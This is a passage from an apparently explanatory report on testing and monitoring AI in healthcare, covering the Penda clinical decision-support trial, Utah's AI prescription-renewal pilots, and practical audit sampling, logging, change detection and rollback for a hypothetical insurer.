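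The raters judged care from the records, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller records, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The patients' own reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician didn't, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

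### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool's effect on patients. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers the tool and left 51 without it, then enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm or a serious lapse in care, such as a missed diagnosis. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing whether the patient's clinician had the tool. Two family doctors, who also didn't know, then separately judged each reported event.

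Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the estimated odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08).

#### Why the two results point different ways

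Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may be due to how patients at each clinic were split between the two groups. At the largest clinic, Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients from those clinics will look worse even if the tool has no effect.

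An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted estimate is the better guide here because it largely compares patients within the same clinic. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

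Even the adjusted result, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, doesn't establish a benefit, because the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

#### Better notes and plans

In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). These better records made no clear difference to patients.

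Only about one in fifty patients had a treatment failure, so most improvements in care went to people who would have recovered without them. The figures in the 2025 study imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of those patients said they weren't feeling better. Many of the errors must have had no effect on recovery within days. Some may matter later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, can cause damage over years, which a 14-day trial would miss.

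Medical records can also improve more than the care does. The software let officers copy parts of the model's suggestions into their notes, and the experts rated those notes. The researchers found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or gave malaria drugs without a positive test. Even a good treatment plan fails if the patient can't afford the drug or stops taking it.

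The same gap could appear at the insurer. A model might help reviewers write clearer refusal letters with better citations while the same patients go without treatment. The insurer should therefore count wrongful refusals and delays, and assess the quality of the letters separately.

Agweyu and colleagues also mention a small Japanese trial in which a language model drafted notes for clinicians to check. The notes improved without losing accuracy, but this doesn't show that patients did better either.

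### What happened to 1,000 red alerts

In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that had triggered red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 in the worst category.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. In at least 484 of the other 716, the clinician had followed at least some of the advice, since only 232 alerts were ignored. The likeliest explanation is that the experts wanted clinicians to do more of what a sound alert recommended.

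In the experiments with planted errors, the danger was that doctors would follow bad advice. Here the more common problem was that clinicians didn't fully use sound advice, which happened at least 723 times in 1,000. About one alert in 24 was unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians shouldn't have followed every one. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how many mistakes the tool marked green.

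The trial also shows why stopping rules can miss rare harms. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, six of them deaths, to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. At one point, a configuration error gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. A similar error at the insurer could release approvals that were meant to wait for a reviewer, so the insurer should test the switch between steps as carefully as it tests the model.

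### Utah's test of automatic prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is a more direct test of letting AI make a decision alone. Patients who have run out of refills can ask an AI system to renew a prescription. State and federal law don't technically allow this, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026), but Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

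The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the terms for a system that can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a treatment plan. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, before the launch in January 2026. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks the details against a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

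The original list had about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and diabetes, contraceptives, and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memo, the Office proposed requiring blood tests for several drugs that were on the list, so the last exclusion is less clear-cut than it sounds.

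The agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic has to report measures such as how often physicians agree with the system, but the pilot agreement does not set thresholds that the results must meet. It also does not specify a result that would return the pilot to the previous phase, although the state can end the pilot at any time.

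The samples are small for such a long list of drugs. Phase one covers 250 patients and about 190 drugs, so physicians could finish it without seeing any renewals of some less common drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter rule of 250 reviews in each class of drug, but in the signed agreement the 250 refers to patients. Even if none of those 250 patients had a serious error, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%. With no serious errors in all 1,250, it would be 0.24%. In phase three, if a fault affected ten renewals a month, a 5% sample would have a 60% chance of including none of them.

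#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

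The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. They promised that phase two would begin only after phase one had been consistently safe, and invited the board to review the data. This was a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger that week, but it didn't address the board's larger objection, because the later phases are meant to end physician approval of each renewal.

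In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the medical argument. The system had pharmacy dispensing records but often lacked the patient's health record, which might show a new kidney problem or a pregnancy. The Office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, without requiring either.

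The pilot's defence was a comparison with ordinary practice. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records, and busy clinics often approve refills in bulk with little individual review. Patients also come to harm when they can't get their drugs. These points are fair, but a pharmacist usually gives an emergency refill only once, while the pilot could renew the same drug repeatedly.

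The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and tightening the rules for several other drugs. Patients renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding and recent surgery, and would need current blood tests and regular physician visits. These proposals followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. An average agreement rate would probably not reveal a danger confined to one drug.

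Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the original prescriber gets no alert when the system renews a prescription, so the doctor who knows the patient best may not notice a mistake. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

#### The agreement figures

Accounts of the results give two agreement rates, 91% and 97%, both from a state data sheet published in May that covers the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, so a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

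The second figure could only go up, because a second physician examined only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second physician who read the accepted renewals might have objected to some of those too.

The system escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of those escalations and thought the remaining 31% were overly cautious. Across all cases, the first physician agreed with the system about 85% of the time. But a program that renewed every request would have matched the physicians about 74% of the time, because they thought most requests should be renewed.

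Unnecessary escalation is the safer kind of mistake, but it takes time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A tuned system would approve requests that the tested version sent to a physician, so the earlier agreement figures wouldn't cover them. Those renewals should go back to phase one.

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reported serious safety incidents. It also said there was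 no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the state had left most outcome measures for later phases.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, so the published figures cover only renewals that needed a physician's approval before taking effect. Fierce Healthcare also reports that only 10% of cases will be checked in phase two, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it takes effect. If the company is allowed to check only 10%, the pilot will skip that full review.

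### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes that pilot's three stages, which follow the same pattern as Doctronic's.

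| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing existing prescriptions | Writing new acne prescriptions |
| Drugs | About 190 at launch | A short list of topical treatments |
| Physician approves each one first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample |

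Nolla's system makes the harder judgement, because nobody has yet diagnosed the patient. But a mistake with a cream usually does less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner, and patients who see their skin getting worse can stop using the cream, so fewer reviews are easier to defend. If a hundred patients were treated without a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would still be 3%.

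Utah seems to have learned from the first pilot. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice, and the state later proposed deleting that clause. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its system's outputs. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new pilots also include outside evaluation.

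Utah is now trying to define what counts as a review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, posted on 24 November for the 2027 session, under which a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Approval in the first stage of either pilot could meet that definition, but checking outputs afterwards or reviewing only a sample could not, however carefully physicians did it.

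### Whether agreement can justify removing review

The rate at which physicians and a model agree doesn't show which is more accurate. If the insurer's model is wrong on 4% of requests, its reviewers are wrong on 6%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they'll agree about 90.5% of the time. The agreement rate would be the same if the two error rates were swapped.

Agreement can also be high because the system and the reviewing physician are missing the same fact. If neither knows about a patient's recent kidney test, both may approve a drug that the patient should no longer take. The 97% figure has this weakness, since physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered. They were also checking an existing recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the rate.

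The best argument for relying on agreement is that outcomes are hard to measure. If it takes 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths, a state that insists on such evidence will have physicians review every renewal indefinitely, and some patients will miss doses while they wait. No one requires an outcome trial before a tired doctor approves refills. But physicians' opinions are a poor substitute for measured outcomes. At Penda, experts thought the records and plans were better with the model, yet the trial found no clear benefit to patients.

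Utah could get better evidence without waiting for 100,000 patients. Physicians could decide a sample of renewals using the full health record, without seeing the system's answer. The state could also track more common outcomes, such as whether another doctor stops the drug or changes the dose within 90 days, and compare their rates with those among patients who renew in the ordinary way. In phase two, it could randomly assign patients to have renewals approved beforehand or checked afterwards, which would test the effect of removing advance approval.

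The evidence needed to move from approving renewals in advance to checking them afterwards should depend on the drug. For an antihistamine such as cetirizine, a high agreement rate and uneventful follow-up calls would be reasonable grounds for the change. A wrong renewal of apixaban could contribute to a fatal bleed before anyone reads the file, so a physician should keep approving each renewal until the state has outcome data for patients taking that drug.

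## Monitoring outputs after release

A staged release shows how the system performed on the cases it handled during those weeks. Afterwards, the insurer's requests change, its reviewers get used to the model, and the model's provider may alter it without telling anyone. Monitoring has to catch the resulting errors soon enough to limit the harm. This is hard because a rise in errors that affects hundreds of requests can take months to show up in an audit.

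### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the difficulties that practitioners meet. Their report, numbered NIST AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, draws on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
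- operations: does the service stay available and consistent?
- human factors: how do people use the system, and does it serve them well?
- security: can attackers break or misuse it?
- compliance: does it follow laws and policies?
- large-scale impacts: what does it do to people's wellbeing more widely?

A dashboard showing that the insurer's model answers every request within ten seconds covers only operations. Detecting wrongful refusals requires monitoring functionality, and detecting that reviewers have stopped reading the files requires monitoring human factors.

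Practitioners lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and often had no correct answers to compare outputs with. They found it hard to detect drift and to assemble logs from separate systems. They also hadn't settled who should monitor, who must fix the problems found, or how often to check. The insurer could easily face all of these problems at once. Its model provider knows when the model changed, a software supplier holds the prompts and searches, and the insurer holds the appeals, so none of them alone can trace a wrongful refusal.

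A consultation like this is good evidence that a problem exists and can turn up problems that researchers have neglected, but it can't show how common a problem is or which controls reduce errors. NIST invited the guests to two of the workshops and drew the third from its own consortium. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign of too little research, though a different guest list might have produced a different pattern. The insurer can use the report to check its monitoring plan for omissions, but needs another source for error rates.

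### What to record for each decision

An investigator can reconstruct how an insurer reached a wrongful refusal only if the insurer kept the right records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bank's advice chatbot whose answers depend on prompt templates, generation settings, guardrail rules and the product catalogue it searches. Engineers can change any of these without changing the model, so a log that records only the model's name omits most of the possible causes of an error.

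For each request, the insurer should keep:

- the time and the exact documents that the model received
- the versions of the model, prompt, policy database and guardrails, with the generation settings
- every search or other tool call, and what it returned
- the model's full answer, with any scores and flags
- the reviewer's name, what they saw, how long they had the file open, their decision and their reason for any override
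- the letter or payment that followed, and any later appeal, complaint or correction

Logs are more useful when the system works in separate steps. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system, in live use since June 2026, whose developers can trace each mistake to a step such as translation. They chose not to train a model on the task because that would have put medical policy in model weights, which the medical team can't read or edit. The system still missed about 28 of the 147 emergencies in a test.

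### Automatic scores and random audits

Automatic scoring detects problems soonest because it covers every output. The insurer's source check normally flags about 200 answers a week. If the model's error rate rose from 4% to 6% and the check detected the new errors as reliably as the old ones, it would flag about 240, and a manager could see the change within a week or two. But the check may miss the new errors, and a new request form could raise the count without any change in the model's accuracy. The insurer therefore has to keep comparing its automatic graders with human labels, as in validation, and audit a random sample of outputs.

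For a random audit, the insurer draws files by lottery from all 10,000 requests, and experts decide each one without seeing the model's answer. The number of files it needs depends on the rise it wants to detect:

n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the usual error rate and p₁ the higher one. The value 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a rise to p₁ (the test's power) at 80%. For a rise from 4% to 6%, n is about 680.

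At 200 audits a month, that takes more than three months. During each of those months, the model gives 200 extra wrong answers, some of which reviewers may correct.

| Error rate rises from 4% to | Audits needed | Time at 200 a month | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,560 | 13 months | 1,280 |
| 6% | 680 | 3.4 months | 680 |
| 8% | 190 | 1 month | 380 |

The smallest rise in errors does the most damage before the audit is likely to find it, because the time to detection grows faster than the error rate shrinks. The insurer can shorten the wait by paying for more audits. If two experts each spend 15 minutes on a file, 200 audits a month take 100 hours and 680 take 340. The extra hours are best spent just after a known change, when a rise is most likely.

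Managers will want to look at the results every month instead of waiting for the 680th file. Suppose they investigate whenever a month's 200 audits turn up 14 or more errors. If the error rate rose to 6%, this rule would catch it in less than a third of months. At the usual error rate, the rule would raise a false alarm in only about 3% of months, but the chance of at least one in a year would be nearly one in three. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, statistics designed for this problem, which let a monitor check the evidence continuously and stop when it is strong enough.

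All of these figures depend on the usual rate being 4%. An insurer that estimated the rate from 1,000 validation files knows it only to within about a percentage point, so the insurer needs more audits than the table shows.

The auditors can also be wrong, and may make the same mistakes as the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example in which clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%. Showing that the overlap is small takes a very large audit. Even a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass the paper's test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. The insurer can't afford an audit that large, but it can give some audited files to a specialist who has more time and can phone the patient's doctor.

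### Errors outside the flagged cases

Auditing only the files that the source check has flagged can miss a rise in errors, even though it saves money and 43% of those files contain errors. Suppose an update makes the model misread a clause while quoting it perfectly, which adds 200 errors that the check can't detect. Errors among the roughly 9,160 unflagged files would rise from 40 to 240, but the audit would show no change because it covers only the flagged files.

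ChatEHR, Stanford Medicine's record-reading system, includes a tool that looks for hospital patients who may be suitable for hospice care. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of feedback on this tool was positive, meaning that a clinician agreed the patient may be suitable. This feedback helps judge the tool's suggestions, but it can't reveal suitable patients whom the tool never suggested.

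The insurer may do best to take all 200 monthly audits from the unflagged files, because reviewers already read the flagged ones. A sample of 200 would normally contain about one error, but about five after the faulty update. An alarm set at four errors would go off in roughly three out of four months after the update, and falsely in about 1% of ordinary months. Spreading the audits over all the files would work far less well, because the model's usual errors would make the new ones harder to detect.

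High-risk cases need extra audits too. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on work at a Canadian cancer registry, suggests choosing cases where the model is uncertain or where a correct answer matters most. A health insurer might also audit refusals of cancer treatment, requests with translated records and any request involving a new drug.

Oversampling flagged files distorts a simple average of the error rates. Suppose auditors find 86 errors in 200 flagged files and one in 200 unflagged files. The simple average is almost 22%, but only 8.4% of all files are flagged. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the caseload gives (8.4% × 43%) + (91.6% × 0.5%), or about 4.1%.

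### Complaints, appeals and overrides

Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, although they are easy for the insurer to count and come from people with a strong reason to speak up. In the earlier example, only a quarter of wrongly refused patients appealed, and hardly anyone would appeal against a wrongful approval. User feedback has the same weakness. One workshop participant told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback.

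Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, if someone takes them seriously. In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent, and found three infrastructure bugs. An insurer should sort complaints by treatment, hospital and model version every week, since ten complaints about the same clause are stronger evidence of a fault than ten unrelated ones.

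The rate at which reviewers override the model is easy to track, but it can hold steady while both the model and its reviewers get worse. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 80 requests and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. They overturn 48 wrongful refusals, and also about 19 correct ones. If wrongful refusals double to 160 while tired reviewers' catch rate halves to 30%, they still overturn 48 wrongful refusals and about 18 correct ones. The override rate barely changes, but the number of patients left with a wrongful refusal rises from 32 to 112. The insurer needs the planted errors described earlier to tell whether the model or its reviewers have changed.

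### Error rates from live systems

Some of the most detailed published monitoring results are for ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask anything about a patient's record. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025, and by 1 December they had held 16,427 conversations with it. The team checked the 719 summaries in a 10% sample for claims that the record didn't support, using a method adapted from VeriFact, an earlier fact-checking system.

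The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. On average, 0.73 of these had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none, so the other half must have averaged more than 3.5. In an earlier check of 447 pilot summaries, the average was 2.49. Manual review found that the errors mostly involved the order of events, confused numbers, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

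An unsupported claim isn't always dangerous, and the checking method can make mistakes. But the summaries of patients' histories would have looked much better if judged by users' ratings alone, since 72.6% of the feedback on them was positive. A busy doctor can find a summary useful without noticing that it puts two operations in the wrong order.

A different Stanford tool, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, seemed to do better. Stanford University (2026) announced that its pilot found the summaries safe and that clinicians who used the tool reported less burnout. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, physicians noted some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations. The tool may be more accurate because its task is different, but physicians reading drafts may also miss hallucinations that a systematic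 check would find.

The way errors are counted can change an audit's result even when the notes are identical. *One note in three* (2026) ran the same test consultations through three AI scribes, products that turn a conversation into a medical note, and then varied the review instructions and the reviewing models. It concludes that differences in method could explain why published audits of scribes report different mixes of errors. An insurer that changes its audit instructions therefore has to score some old files under both versions, or it may mistake the effect of stricter instructions for a decline in the model's performance.

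Suppliers' figures need the same care. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, studied Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, where several of them work. Error reports fell from 79% of clinicians' comments in September to 30% in December. Clinicians left 107 comments over the whole period, and the share reporting errors would also fall if satisfied clinicians began to comment more. In testing, the system completed 99.6% of its notes after automatic retries, but a completed note can still be wrong.

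Other hospitals mainly publish usage figures. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers how staff at Duke's hospitals use a similar record-search system, but not task performance or patient outcomes.

### Changes that nobody announced

Deployers can check for unannounced changes to a model at very little cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which customers use a provider's models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged only unusually large shifts.

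They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of almost one per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nearly all involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A deployer therefore can't assume that an open model stays the same when another company hosts it. Two hosting companies declined to give details, and another two didn't reply.

The method detects that something has changed but doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. In one case, the provider seems to have changed only how the software converts the model's output into text. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned the probabilities that the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output and reports testing it on 131 endpoints.

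Tests on real tasks can show how a model change affects outputs. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Login and database functions stayed stable across models, but structured output changed more. One model wrapped its answer in extra data, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. Similar format changes could make an insurer's software reject or misread a correct "approve". One database function also passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, although the model name had not changed. The researchers suspect an unannounced model change, but random variation could also explain the result in so small a test.

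A system can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its programming tool in March and April 2026.

| Change | Effect | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | Users found the tool less intelligent | 34 days |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour, with a bug that kept clearing it | The tool became forgetful and repetitive | 15 days |
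| An instruction to keep answers short | One test showed a 3% drop | 4 days |

The shorter-answers instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. An insurer that splits its error rates by software version and type of request has a better chance of telling such faults apart.

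### What to retest

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down what the system must do, group their tests by risk, and block any update that fails in any one group, even if its overall average is good. They admit they set their own thresholds by intuition. For the insurer, the amount of retesting should depend on what has changed.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full validation, including groups, repeated runs, confidence thresholds and reviewers' catch rate |
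| New prompt or settings | The full set of decision cases, plus the output format |
| New policy documents | Cases that depend on the changed clauses, and a check that searches no longer return the old ones |
| New tool or permission | Failed searches, forbidden actions and access rights, on copies of the live systems |
| New guardrail or grader | Catch and false-alarm rates against human labels |

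Confidence thresholds and reviewers belong in the first row because both were adjusted to the old model. A new version might assign 90% confidence far more often or make errors that reviewers haven't learned to recognise.

A drop in total errors can also hide new mistakes. Suppose a new version corrects 200 of the old version's 400 monthly errors but gets wrong 150 requests that the old one got right. Errors fall to 350, but 150 people are worse off. The insurer can find these cases by running both versions on the same month's files. Since each answer is either "approve" or "refuse", the versions disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Experts therefore need to read only the 350 files where the versions disagree, instead of all 10,000, to learn how much better the new version is and where it is worse.

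This comparison requires access to both versions, which the insurer won't have after an unannounced change. It can prepare by storing 500 old requests with the model's answers and rerunning the requests every week. If more answers change than in ordinary repeat runs, the experts should read the files whose answers changed.

Retesting is affordable once the test cases exist. Hyperscribe's developers spent about $3,600 on computing to test each version on 823 cases, although preparing the scoring criteria had taken clinicians 919 hours. The largest improvement among the seven versions came with new underlying models, while changes to prompts and data formats made little difference. Provider updates can therefore help as well as harm, so a deployer that refuses them all may keep errors that a newer model would avoid.

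### Stopping and rolling back

An alarm protects patients only if somebody has to act on it, so the insurer should decide before release what action each threshold requires. After a confirmed wrongful refusal of urgent treatment, the insurer could stop using the model for that treatment the same day. After four errors in the sample of unflagged files, it could return all approvals to reviewers while experts investigate.

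The head of claims could have the power to stop the system, with a deputy covering nights and holidays. Neither should need permission from the team that built it or from a manager whose bonus depends on its savings. Some stops will be false alarms, and the insurer has to accept the extra work they create for reviewers. If the head of claims is blamed for every false alarm, they will wait too long before stopping the system again.

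A rollback could go as follows:

1. Staff hold all letters and payments that haven't gone out.
2. They restore the last version that passed validation, along with its prompt, settings and guardrails. If the provider has withdrawn that version, they switch to the manual process.
3. They run a short test, because an old prompt may not work with a new policy database.
4. They search the logs for every decision that the faulty version made, and reviewers decide those cases again, starting with urgent refusals.
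5. They tell the affected patients and doctors, and withdraw wrongful approvals before treatment where they can.
6. Once developers have found and fixed the cause, the system goes through validation and a staged release again.

Providers sometimes roll back an update for everyone, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2025, but a deployer can't count on it. In response to its 2026 faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. The insurer can introduce its own changes the same way. It can also rehearse the manual process twice a year to find out how many requests its remaining reviewers can handle.

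### Detailed logs and patients' privacy

The record an investigator uses to explain a refusal also contains the patient's diagnosis, treatment and dealings with the insurer. Removing names gives limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify someone. Privacy promises to business customers can also stop companies from sharing logs that would help trace a fault.

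The insurer can reduce the privacy risk and still keep the evidence. Its log can point to documents in the medical file instead of copying them, as long as the insurer keeps the version that the model read. Auditors can work with case numbers while a separate team keeps the list that matches them to patients' names. Dashboards need only counts, and engineers who investigate slow responses don't need to see diagnoses. The insurer should also record who opens the logs.

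To find out whether a model treats groups of patients differently, an insurer has to know which group each patient belongs to, and that may mean keeping sensitive data it would otherwise delete. Deleting full records early protects patients from a leak, but may leave a wrongly refused patient without proof. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record of each refusal until the time for appeals and legal claims has passed, and to delete the text of routine approvals sooner, apart from the audited sample. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping high-risk systems' logs would be too short for harms that take a year to appear.

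### Outcomes that come late or never

Audits check whether a decision was right given the evidence, but the insurer also needs to know what happened to the patient. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes such outcomes as often late, expensive to collect or missing. If the model refuses a patient a scan, the patient may find out about a tumour a year later. By then the provider may have replaced the model twice, so the outcome is evidence about a version no longer in use. The log has to link each outcome to the version that made the decision, and the new version has to be tested even if the old one had good results.

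Refusals are harder to monitor than approvals. The insurer receives bills and medical records after an operation it approves, but if it refuses one, the patient may pay privately, switch insurers or give up without the insurer finding out. A monitoring system that treats the absence of later records as success would count all of these patients as correctly refused.

The insurer can collect some of the missing outcomes itself. Staff could phone a random sample of refused patients after 30 and 90 days, much as the researchers in Kenya phoned patients after clinic visits, and ask whether they had been treated elsewhere or had got worse. The insurer can also track earlier signs. ChatEHR's team tracks whether patients flagged by its screening tools receive the recommended service, and found that 20% of those whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for hospice care were referred to it. The insurer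 could similarly count emergency admissions in the 90 days after a refusal, although sicker patients will have more of them whatever the model's output.

For low-risk treatments such as physiotherapy, the insurer could also approve a small random share of the borderline requests it would otherwise refuse, and compare those patients with the ones it refused. The comparison would show how refusals affect patients, which an audit of the paperwork cannot measure. Approving these requests costs money, and it would be wrong to do this for operations that might injure someone.

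## Surveys and interviews on what organisations do

Most organisations publish no results from their AI systems, so researchers have to ask them whether they test and monitor these systems. The answers depend on who replies and on how much an organisation must do to answer yes.

### Who approves a use

In regulated fields, the rules mostly come from outside the organisation. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, recruited through professional networks, referrals and direct approaches. Those in defence and car safety described adapting their work to export law and safety standards, while business software companies with no sector regulator had to create their own rules. At one national government's digital service, about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day while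 managers were still writing the policies for it.

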